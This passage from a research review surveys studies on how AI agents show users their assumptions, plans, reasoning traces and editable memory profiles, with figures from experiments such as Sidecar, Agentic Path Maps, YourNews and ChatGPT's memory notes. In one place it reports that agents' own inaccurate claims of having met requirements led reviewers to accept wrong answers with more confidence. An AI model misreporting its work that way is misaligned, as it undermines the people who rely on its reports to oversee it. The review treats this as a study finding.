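With Stepwise and Phasewise, people felt more in control, but their results didn't clearly improve. Here the results could improve, but people ended up less confident in their decisions and reported a high mental workload. In some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse. The earlier worked example included the possibility that users change right assumptions to wrong ones, and this is some evidence that people do the same to plans.

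Some of the flaws would have been hard to spot without knowing how the agent worked. A plan that covered the whole request but put two actions into one step scored only 2 out of 5, because the agent might carry out one action and drop the other. The tutorial explained this rule, but such a plan looks fine to someone who just wants the television repaired. Low trust scores may be partly due to people easily forgetting the rule.

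The study also measured whether results were task-valid, but it provides little evidence about whether they were user-valid. Participants worked from requests that the researchers had given them, so they had no unstated preferences for a plan to violate. In the flight request, a traveller with an important meeting next Wednesday asks for a morning flight to Amsterdam tomorrow and a flight home tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is Wednesday, the traveller will miss the meeting. He and colleagues classed the agent's plan as correct because it followed the request. A real traveller might have noticed the problem on seeing the dates written out, and a plan ought to make this kind of correction easy.

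People approving plans in their own work know what they want, but they probably read less carefully than the participants in this experiment. Half of the experiment's plans were imperfect and the researchers were asking about trust, so participants had good reason to pay attention. Someone whose agent has produced 20 good plans in a row has less reason to. Plans are also usually longer than the consent prompts in *Options, Not Clicks*, which most participants didn't read carefully.

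Users can check only what the plan contains, however carefully they read it. Several people who used Stepwise and Phasewise wanted to see a result before they edited anything, in some cases because the assumptions or the plan didn't show how the AI would calculate something. One expected errors in the code even if the plan looked reasonable. Kazemitabaar and colleagues therefore suggest that an assistant could first attempt the whole task without interruption, then give the user many chances to check and change what it did.

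## What changes when assumptions are shown during or after the work?

Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest letting the assistant finish and then letting the user change what it did. This is appealing for agents because an agent may run for several minutes and make many choices, and few people would want to answer a question about each one. Some choices also come up only during the work. For example, the Seattle Aquarium charged different prices on different days, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the three Magentic-UI users who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as an average or the weekend price only. The agent couldn't have asked about this at the start because it hadn't seen the prices yet.

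Eight of the twelve people in that study wanted to do something else while the agent worked and review the result later. Several also changed their goal after seeing part of the result, for example by adding dishes to an order once they saw the menu.

The objection to showing assumptions during or after the work is that late corrections waste work. If an agent picks the wrong dataset two minutes into a half-hour run, a user who finds out a minute later loses one minute of work, and a user who finds out at the end may lose 28. In the earlier worked example, showing an assumption was worthwhile if users corrected at least 36% of the wrong ones. If redoing the work lowers the value of a correction from 0.7 to 0.3, they have to correct at least 83% for it to be worthwhile.

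Some actions can't be corrected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human reviewers have no meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change or receive the wrong evidence. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) add that a small mistake can spread quickly because agents act across many systems at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people need to assess an agent's work while the agent is running, because reviewing the output alone doesn't reliably catch errors.

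These arguments are strongest for payments, deletions and messages to other people. They matter less for searching and drafting, which an agent can usually repeat. An agent could therefore work freely until its first irreversible step and show its assumptions before taking it. Task size also matters. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) could treat live monitoring as optional, but they had given their agents relatively small tasks, which made later review easier.

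### Reading the raw trace

Most agents already display a trace, a running record of their reasoning and actions. A patient reader could find many of the agent's assumptions in it. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten of them often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent "looking at the wrong folder". But they mostly found the traces illegible and watching them a waste of time. One person without a technical background said "I basically trust it" and had given up on checking.

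Checking after the run has similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained defects that produced no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding defects on some tasks than others.

Raw reasoning traces may be unsuitable for showing to people because they serve a different purpose. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of trace, including those from the reasoning model R1. Training other models on R1's traces improved their accuracy the most, but people found these traces the hardest to understand and the most frustrating to read, and found summaries easier to follow.

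In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning traces help people get the right answer. They gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions, along with an AI assistant that was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

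| Average result | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw the full trace solved the fewest problems but didn't realise it. The trace may not be the only cause, because this group also used a different model and had to reveal the answer themselves. Both models scored 5 out of 10 on these problems, so the accuracy of their answers doesn't explain the gap, but the quality of their writing might. Comparing the first two groups is fairer because they used the same model. The summary made people trust the assistant more but didn't help them solve more problems.

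Logic problems have one right answer for everyone, so this experiment couldn't test whether a summary helps people spot a wrong guess about what they want. Spotting a wrong guess should be easier than finding a flaw in an argument, as long as the summary mentions the guess.

### Listing the assumptions after the run

A better display might highlight the assumptions and keep most of the trace in the background. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this with Magentic-UI after their first study showed how much people missed. They began by testing three summaries of finished tasks on 12 people, who had to judge whether the agent's answer was right. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's actions, another was a paragraph with links to screenshots, and the third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind the answer.

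When the answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. These figures are only suggestive, because each summary was used with different tasks. People's explanations for their mistakes are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process well but hides errors within each step.

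The researchers then added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this version and four with little more than the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
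| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. People who caught an error seemed to do so faster, but people who missed one were more confident that the answer was right. With only 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain. Still, the last row resembles the result for the trait charts at MIT, which raised trust without any detectable effect on what people did.

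The rise in false confidence may have come more from the list of requirements than from the list of assumptions. The researchers wrote both lists by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it. But the assumptions could reassure people too. One participant accepted an answer partly because "the assumptions make sense to me as well".

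The test also gave the assumptions little chance to be useful. Participants had to imagine that the tasks were their own, and each task had a fixed right answer. Half of them said the list would help more in everyday use. Three disagreed with an assumption on the list and would have changed it if the task had been theirs, but an accuracy score can't measure that kind of correction. Two participants, including one of these three, worried that a short or empty list had probably left something out.

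Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, studied decisions based on long documents, where people do have views of their own. They first interviewed five professionals, three of whom wanted to see the assumptions and alternatives behind a recommendation. One of the three said that "solving the wrong problem faster is still the wrong problem", and so also wanted the model to ask multiple-choice clarifying questions.

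Their system, also called Criticality, divides a model's reasoning into parts that the user can edit, such as its purpose, assumptions and implications. It searches the documents for evidence about each claim and labels what it finds as supporting, neutral or contradictory. These labels give users a way to check assumptions about the world, which participants in the Nivea experiment had to investigate for themselves.

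Thirteen people each made two decisions, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who didn't know which system a person had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better. Their ratings are stronger evidence than users' opinions of their own work. However, Criticality also gives feedback on the quality of the reasoning, and prompting people to consider purpose and implications may help them write a fuller rationale whether or not they correct any assumptions.

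### Decision cards while the agent works

Showing assumptions during the run could save some of the work that a late correction would waste. WaitGPT, a 2024 system by Xie, Zheng and colleagues, turns data analysis code into a diagram as the model writes it, so that users can follow the analysis and correct it partway through. Pu and colleagues point out that this works only where the code makes the process visible. *AdaLens* (2026) presents a long analysis as a storyline. Users can click on a finding or a column of data to have the agent focus on it or ignore it, and can pause or end a line of work.

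Both of these systems require the user to follow the analysis, whereas Pu and colleagues designed Sidecar for people who are waiting for an agent and would otherwise check their email. Sidecar is a browser extension that adds a small chat window beside the agent's own. A second, faster model reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its output so far, including code that the page doesn't display. It then writes the decision cards mentioned earlier and explore cards, which suggest directions the user might want to take.

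When the user clicks on a decision, its card opens and shows the evidence for it. In the paper's example, a product manager is building an app for organising shared meals. One card shows that the agent has chosen a formula for how many dishes to prepare, along with the code that contains it. Sidecar doesn't extract any decisions until it has collected a minimum amount of evidence, which should reduce the number it invents. For video generation, where the agent reveals little of its reasoning, Sidecar samples frames from the finished clip.

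Sidecar can't change the main agent's work. A user who disagrees with a card can stop the agent or prepare a message for its next turn. Participants liked this separation because they could think aloud without the agent acting on a half-formed idea. But a correction works only if the agent understands and follows the message.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tested Sidecar. Half made short promotional videos and the other half built small web apps. Everyone did one task with Sidecar and one without it, and the instructions deliberately left many choices open. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute. People spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. The log couldn't detect every distraction, though. One participant working without Sidecar kept the agent on screen while using their phone.

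The participants also rated each version from 1 to 7. These are the medians:

| Statement or measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| I made more progress while the agent was working | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| I spotted unrequested choices by the AI | 5.0 | 6.0 |
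| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The first four differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. The last two results are awkward for Sidecar, because its decision cards are meant to help users notice the agent's choices. But people are poor judges of how many choices they have missed, so someone who overlooked ten decisions in the ordinary version could sincerely report noticing everything.

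The interviews were more favourable. Six participants said Sidecar had helped them discover an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised partway through that they wanted a different game from the one the agent was building, and stepped in. With the ordinary version, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished app appeared.

Some choices don't need a card. A designer who didn't write code had no opinion about cards describing an algorithm in the app, because they had meant to leave those details to the agent. They would rather have known why the agent had picked a particular font. In this report's terms, the designer's request was underspecified about the font but not about the algorithm. A system can't tell from the prompt alone which of the two matters to the designer, because the prompt mentioned neither.

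The timing of suggestions also mattered. One participant was happy to think one step ahead, but new suggestions kept arriving while they were considering the previous one, so they ended up in a loop of planning. This probably explains part of the rise in mental demand, though some of the extra thinking was welcome because it was about the task rather than the display.

The study can't separate the effect of the cards from that of the chat window. Fourteen of the 16 participants typed in the chat, often to plan their next step, and the chat alone could have kept them on the page. Pu and colleagues didn't have anyone independently grade the videos and apps, or count how many of the agent's unwanted choices remained at the end. Participants rated their own success about the same with and without Sidecar.

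### Showing what the agent could have done instead

Even when a card is accurate, a novice who reads "statistical method: linear regression" may not know what else the agent could have chosen or whether the result would have been different. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues criticize systems like Criticality for relying on the user to notice a problem and know the alternatives. Their Agentic Path Maps instead show several complete routes through a task, with the result of each.

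To work out how such displays could look, they searched for research on related problems, narrowed 2,402 papers down to 56, and drew eight design decisions from them. A designer first has to settle why to show alternatives and how the choices depend on one another, then who generates or selects the alternatives, and when. After that, the designer must choose how many to show and how much to explain, and finally how to draw the display and what users can do with it.

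Their experiment varied only the number of alternatives. The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't expert analysts. Each considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and how size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. For each question, experts had previously specified many defensible ways to analyse the data, and an AI agent carried out nine of them. Some results were positive and others negative, depending on choices such as which other factors to take into account.

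Participants first recorded their best guess and a range of plausible values. For one question they then saw a single analysis, which was always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw either three or nine analyses in a grid, with a column for each analysis and a row for each possible choice. Afterwards they recorded their beliefs again. The main measure was the Weight of Advice:

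Weight of Advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

If someone starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6, their Weight of Advice is 0.6. It would be 0 if they had ignored the result and 1 if they had adopted it. For people who saw several results, the formula used the most extreme result in the direction they moved. Someone who started at 0, saw −10, 2 and 10, and ended at 2 would score 0.2.

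Seeing several analyses lowered the Weight of Advice by 0.28, a standardised effect of −0.63, which the researchers class as very large. People's final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results. The researchers treat a high Weight of Advice as overreliance because each single analysis was defensible but one-sided.

This comparison is close to a worst case for the single analysis. An agent that happened to choose a middling approach would have misled people less, although they wouldn't have known it had done so. The researchers also removed some extreme scores, which they hadn't planned to do when they registered the study.

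Reviewing the grid took an extra 138 seconds. People also rated the material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more burdensome on nine-point scales. They may have put slightly more productive effort into understanding the material, but that difference was uncertain.

The researchers had expected people to give a wider range of plausible values after seeing several analyses, since the results disagreed even about whether the effect was positive or negative. But the ranges hardly changed. Seeing the analyses seems to have changed people's best guesses more than their certainty. Seven participants said that the grid had made them less certain, but others settled on the middle result or looked for the one correct analysis.

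Showing nine analyses instead of three produced small further changes in most measures. The Weight of Advice fell by another 0.08 and people spent another 26 seconds on the grid, but these estimates are so uncertain that the true differences could be in either direction. Three analyses may be enough for a reader, and showing fewer saves the user time. It doesn't save any computing, though, because the researchers chose the lowest, middle and highest of the nine results, and an agent would have to run all nine analyses to find them.

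The main evidence for showing alternatives is that only six of the 48 participants named a specific one when the researchers asked what they would try next. Another ten wanted to change the statistical model or the other factors in some general way, and one of these admitted they weren't sure what a different approach would involve. A list of assumptions would probably have given such people little to correct, because they could see what the agent had done but not what else it could have done.

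The same should apply to some personal choices. A family buying aquarium tickets would learn little from the line "standard admission" alone unless they also saw the resident price. Seeing both prices would also help them judge how much the choice mattered.

People can also misuse alternatives. One participant chose the analysis that best matched their beliefs, and two others worried that the grid would encourage researchers to pick the result they liked. Picking a favourite is the right way to choose a font or ticket type, but a bad way to find out whether having children affects the rate of affairs. A display should therefore make clear whether it is asking for a preference or reporting a disagreement about the facts.

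The alternatives are also hard to produce. Each analysis was reasonable because its options came from the experts' list, but an agent would have to think of the options itself. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since five choices with three options each give 243. CONTRA discards a clarifying question if both answers lead to the same result, and a similar test could remove many of these combinations. And an agent can compare ticket prices for several routes, but it can't buy the tickets in several ways and let the user choose afterwards.

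### Asking first

The Sidecar study compared its display with an ordinary agent, and the Path Maps experiment compared its own with a single analysis. Neither tested an agent that asked questions before starting, so the results can't show whether the displays cause less friction than questions would. In 138 seconds, a person could answer several multiple-choice questions of the kind that Claude Code asks. A novice analyst couldn't answer some of them, such as which statistical model they prefer, but others would settle what the user wants before the agent had done any work.

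People may also dislike questions less than is often assumed. In the first Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that six of the 12 participants appreciated the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them. Two of the six asked for the questions to be grouped into a single interruption. The participants were watching the agent work in a laboratory, and might have been less patient if they had left to do something else.

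A direct comparison would need people to bring their own tasks, so that an assumption could conflict with something they wanted. Some could answer a few questions at the start, while others saw assumptions or alternatives at the end. Researchers would have to count the time spent redoing work, which didn't arise in the Path Maps experiment because participants only reported their beliefs. The comparison would also need tasks where the agent had guessed correctly.

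## Does letting people edit a lasting profile improve the results?

The corrections described so far mostly affected one task. A user profile lasts longer, so each edit can improve or worsen many later answers. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) tested an editable profile in a news recommender called YourNews. Editing seemed to do harm, although they had expected it to help.

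YourNews built each profile from keywords in the articles the user had opened. A keyword had a higher weight if it was common in an article but rare in others. The system then scored new articles by how well their own weights matched the profile:

similarity = (profile · article) / (length of profile × length of article)

The dot means the same as in the earlier formula for probes, and a length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a profile gives "school" a weight of 3 and "shooting" a weight of 2. An article about a school shooting, with weights of 2 and 1, scores 0.99. An article about shooting a film, with weights of 0 and 3, scores 0.55. If the user removes "school" from the profile, the scores become 0.45 and 1, and the wrong article ranks first.

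Users of YourNews could remove a keyword from their profile by clicking on it, restore it or add a new one, and the recommendations changed immediately. A second version hid the profile. Ten graduate students played the part of analysts and collected articles for reports on school security and food contamination, using the editable version for one topic and the hidden-profile version for the other.

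| Average result | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles in the report that were relevant | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, school security | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Share of main events covered, food contamination | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Articles closed within five seconds, second session | 23% | 33% |
| Overall experience, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The recommendations were also worse with the editable profile. With the hidden profile, more than 90% of the top recommendations in the second session were relevant on average, while the ten students' figures for the editable one average about 71%. People still tended to prefer the editable version, though the difference in the last row wasn't statistically significant.

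### Did the edits cause the harm?

On the school security topic, the two students who left their profiles alone got top-20 lists that were 94% and 100% relevant. The student who made the most changes, 16 in all, got 30%. Ahn and colleagues estimated that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one. This estimate is fragile because they chose the multiplier that best fitted ten people's results, and one student made 15 of the 29 removals. On the food topic, the number of edits explained only 16% of the variation in results.

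Students may also have edited because their results were already poor. The student who edited the most started the second session with a list that was less than 40% relevant and could have been trying to repair it. But edits in the first session could have caused that bad start, so the order of events doesn't show whether poor results led to editing or editing led to poor results.

The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence than the link with the number of edits, because the researchers randomly assigned which version each student used for each topic. But the sample is tiny, and two students had much worse lists than the others on their topics. Both had received good recommendations with the hidden profile (95% and 79% relevant), so they weren't simply bad at using the system.

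Some of the edits may have been more sensible than they look. YourNews kept recommending articles that repeated what the students already knew, and the students may have removed keywords to push these articles down. The scoring still counted repeated articles as relevant, so such edits would have lowered the score. In this report's terms, the repeated articles were task-valid but no longer user-valid. But this doesn't easily explain why the students' own reports also got worse.

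An earlier study by Waern, which Ahn and colleagues discuss, found that editing improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones, and that users couldn't tell which kind they had. Ahn and colleagues had hoped that showing users the effect of an edit immediately would solve this. Immediate feedback did help EluciDebug's users, who could see when a hockey message was in the wrong folder, but YourNews users couldn't see the good articles that had dropped off their list.

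In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky tested a different kind of profile, made up of articles that users had marked as interesting or unwanted. With twenty students, the editable version was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than one that learned only from their reading. The test covered two topics in two stages, and in all four cases the student who had made the most changes got the worst recommendations. In three of those cases, however, a student who had changed nothing got recommendations that were almost as bad.

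Editing has worked better when it applies only to the current search. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Koenemann and Belkin in which people did 15% better when they could see and change the terms a system had added to their query. A searcher knows what they want now, whereas someone editing a profile has to predict what they will want from articles they haven't seen.

### The reply from personalised search

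Ahn later tried to make the effects of editing a profile easier to predict. *Adaptive Visualization for Focused Personalized Information Retrieval* (Ahn, 2010) describes Adaptive VIBE, a search tool that places documents and the terms in the user's profile on a two-dimensional map. When the user drags a term, the related documents move with it, so the user can see which documents depend on that term.

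In a full user study, people again acted as analysts, using either an ordinary text-based personalised search or one of two versions of the map. The map made the search results more precise and helped people find more varied information. When the profile also contained named people, places and organisations, the notes people saved were more precise. Ahn, Brusilovsky and Han returned to the case for open profiles in search in a 2015 paper.

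These results show that an editable profile needn't do harm. They are weaker evidence that the editing helped, because the comparison was between a map and a list. People might have searched better with the map even if they couldn't edit it.

Di Sciascio and Brusilovsky later studied a search tool with many controls and found that it beat a simpler one when users actively used all the controls. This finding is the opposite of the pattern in YourNews but has the same weakness, since people who use every control may differ from those who don't.

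The earlier worked example helps to explain how a profile editor can be either very useful or harmful. Suppose a line in a profile is 95% likely to be right, ten later requests will rely on it, and reading it costs the user 0.05 once. For a single request, a line this likely to be right was never worth showing. Over ten requests, showing it gains:

10 × 0.05 × r = 0.5r

Here r is the correction rate, so showing the line is worthwhile if users correct more than 10% of the wrong ones.

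Harmful edits add up in the same way. If users change 5% of the right lines to wrong ones, they lose 10 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.475. Correcting every wrong line would gain 0.5, which is less than this loss and the reading time combined. If users made harmful changes at the rate RoomLine's callers did, about 0.3%, showing the line would be worthwhile once they corrected about 16% of the wrong lines.

YourNews users probably made more harmful changes than that, because they had to guess how a keyword would affect a ranking. An editable profile is therefore likely to work best for facts people know about themselves, such as the state they live in.

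### What chat assistants remember

Chat assistants store much of their memory as ordinary sentences, which are easier to judge than keyword weights. ChatGPT uses a tool named "bio" to save short notes about details that might be useful later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 of these notes from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. ChatGPT appears to have saved 96% of the notes without being asked, based on a search for phrases like "remember".

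GPT-4o classified 77% of the notes as repeating or summarising what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. In one case, a request for "bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana". The 65 people with notes had about 32 each, so a typical profile would contain about three doubtful ones. Some of those may have been correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files the users had uploaded.

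About half of the notes (52%) described someone's state of mind, and most of these recorded a desire, so ChatGPT's memory is partly a lasting intent model. One example in the study is a note that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, but 35% of the people with notes had some about their health. These labels are rough, since GPT-4o applied them and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on the legal categories of personal data.

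ChatGPT also draws on earlier conversations through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". OpenAI says that saved memories remain until the user deletes them, but details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it considers helpful. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that, since June 2026, ChatGPT has also updated memories as time passes.

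Several companies now let people inspect these profiles. Claude's users can edit or delete items and choose whether it remembers sensitive topics (Bonifacic, 2026, *How to edit Claude's memory*). Google's assistant Gemini also lets users edit its memory (Campbell, 2026, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*). ChatGPT has a Memory Summary, but it may not show everything ChatGPT remembers from past chats (Komando, 2026, *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you*).

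A summary is quick to read but gives users less exact control than a list of separate notes. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the switch to a summary was very disruptive because they had been using saved memories "as a lightweight configuration layer". *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) offers some support for short, readable memories. Its model personalised answers better from a memory of about 2,000 tokens than other models did from whole conversation histories of 32,000 tokens. The paper argues that users could read such a memory and correct misunderstandings in it.

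### Inferring needs from a screen

Assistants can also learn from what people do outside the chat. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a General User Model, which draws conclusions from sources such as screenshots, notifications and files. It separates factual observations from propositions, which are inferences with a stated confidence. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the model assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, but only 0.4 to the proposition that they need to buy or rent a suit, because they may own one.

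An assistant can use the confidence score to decide how to act on the guess. Based on the earlier worked example, asking the user is the better choice at 0.4. If the profile recorded only "needs a suit", the assistant would have no reason to ask, and the profile would remain wrong after the wedding.

Editing such a profile can create contradictions. If the teacher with the aquarium tickets moves to Oregon and changes the state in their profile, it may still contain a note that they qualify for resident prices in Seattle. *Semantic Commit* (2025) addresses this problem for stored instructions, such as the file where Claude Code users describe how it should work. The system helps people see whether and how a new entry conflicts with an old one. They can then revise, add or delete entries.

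The paper argues that people often need to help resolve a conflict, because the right change may depend on a detail only they know. The teacher might have moved but kept a job in Washington State. A system that automatically replaced every mention of Washington would then introduce a new mistake.

### Inferences that people find intrusive

Showing people everything an assistant has inferred might upset them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, tested this with 18 regular ChatGPT users. They adapted the General User Model to work on exported chats and linked each inference to the messages behind it. In the paper's example, someone asks for help writing an email to request sick leave, and the system infers with 78% confidence that they may feel pressured by work while ill.

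Each participant rated about 12 inferences about themselves. They chose half, and the system added the ones it identified as most sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and were mostly curious about them. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It was 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. This suggests that an assistant would alarm people less if it showed inferences as it made them instead of revealing a whole profile months later, though the study didn't test that.

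Many of the uncomfortable inferences were also wrong, often because the system misunderstood why something was in the chat. It treated details in a pasted job description as facts about the person applying, and it treated a single request as a habit. One participant had brainstormed for a class on acting for business, and the system recorded an interest in acting. People wanted to correct inferences like these, and they used the linked messages to work out what had gone wrong.

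Correction doesn't help when an inference is right but unwelcome. People rated 15 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity, and wanted limits on who could use them. Comfort ratings averaged 3.75 for ChatGPT, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Some also wanted an inference to expire once the task was over.

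Someone might therefore delete a correct inference and get a less useful answer, as happened when people deleted keywords in YourNews. A study that measured only answer quality would count this edit as harmful, even if the person was happy with the trade.

The participants were very familiar with AI, and they rated the inferences without editing them. A system could draw these inferences from the participants' chats, but ChatGPT had not necessarily drawn them.

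Rewording a question can also stop the assistant from making some inferences. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords questions to make them less personal. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the reworded questions avoided linking the sensitive information to the user. However, the assistant then doesn't know that the user is the one who needs help, which could matter for the answer.

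### Upkeep and stale entries

A profile helps only if someone keeps it up to date, and many people probably won't. Only four of the 20 NewsMe students edited their profiles in the first stage that allowed it, and three did in the next, even though the researchers had just introduced them to the system.

Many users may not know there is a profile to check. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some believed that an assistant's memory lasted for only one conversation, so they started a new chat when they wanted it to forget something. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. One interviewee, an AI researcher, had never used the memory function.

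Neglecting a profile matters because an old entry can keep affecting answers without anyone noticing. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an example. Illingworth had told an AI research tool to return only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in Illingworth's field later began to appear as preprints and company reports, which the tool left out for months with no sign of an error. Illingworth opened the memory file only after wondering why colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found.

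Outdated memories can also override the present request. If the profile still contained "teaches in Washington State", an assistant might price the next school trip at resident rates even though the teacher now lived in Oregon. It would repeat the original mistake, this time with a note that seemed to justify it. *Memadapter* (2026) describes MemSyco-Bench, a benchmark in which 350 of the 1,550 cases test whether a model follows the latest valid memory. The benchmark also distinguishes whether a memory is related to a question from whether it is a good reason for a particular answer.

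*OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems tended to retrieve something even when nothing they had stored was relevant. The models then gave these memories too much attention and could stray from the question. Better retrieval would reduce the problem without any work from the user. An assistant could also mention the profile entry it was using ("Using resident prices because you teach in Washington State"), which would give the teacher a reason to correct the entry when it affected an answer. This approach, called implicit confirmation, would spare people from regularly reviewing the whole list.

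### Edits that change less than they seem to

Even when people maintain their profiles, their edits may not have the intended effect. A changed memory, like most other edits, normally reaches a chat assistant as text, which the assistant may not follow. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, ChatGPT's score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. At that score, a correct entry could still often have no effect.

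Deleting an entry can also leave copies elsewhere. OpenAI advises people who want to remove a saved memory to also delete the chat where they first mentioned the information. They need to check the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps too. Turning saved memory off doesn't delete what ChatGPT has already saved. Someone who sees a deleted entry disappear could easily believe that ChatGPT no longer has the information.

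*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could still reveal a code after researchers deleted the record of it. The agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When asked for the code directly, the agent gave it in about two-thirds of cases. Agents that had never seen the code never produced it. The information survived in other notes the agent had made from the original record, some of which didn't contain the exact code. The study didn't cover commercial assistants, which may delete more thoroughly.

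*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) studies a more complete form of deletion. The system records which parts of memory came from each exchange, so it can leave all of them out when the user asks to delete that exchange. It revealed fewer deleted answers than a model that was only told to forget them. But the deleted exchange could already have influenced other parts of memory, and a test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange. Rebuilding the memory without that exchange would remove this trace.

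An interface could help by showing what a deletion affects. Before a user deletes "teaches in Washington State", it could list the other notes that came from the same conversation. Afterward, it could answer an earlier question again so the user could check whether the answer had changed.

### Rights under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include a company's conclusions about someone as well as what they typed. Article 15(3) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories, including the memory notes. Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive categories such as health.

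People can also ask a company to correct inaccurate data under Article 16 and, in some circumstances, to erase it under Article 17. These rights are simplest to use for facts such as a name or address. They are harder to use for a note that someone fears failure, because the person and the company may disagree about whether it is inaccurate. People also can't tell from a copy of the notes which answers the notes have affected.
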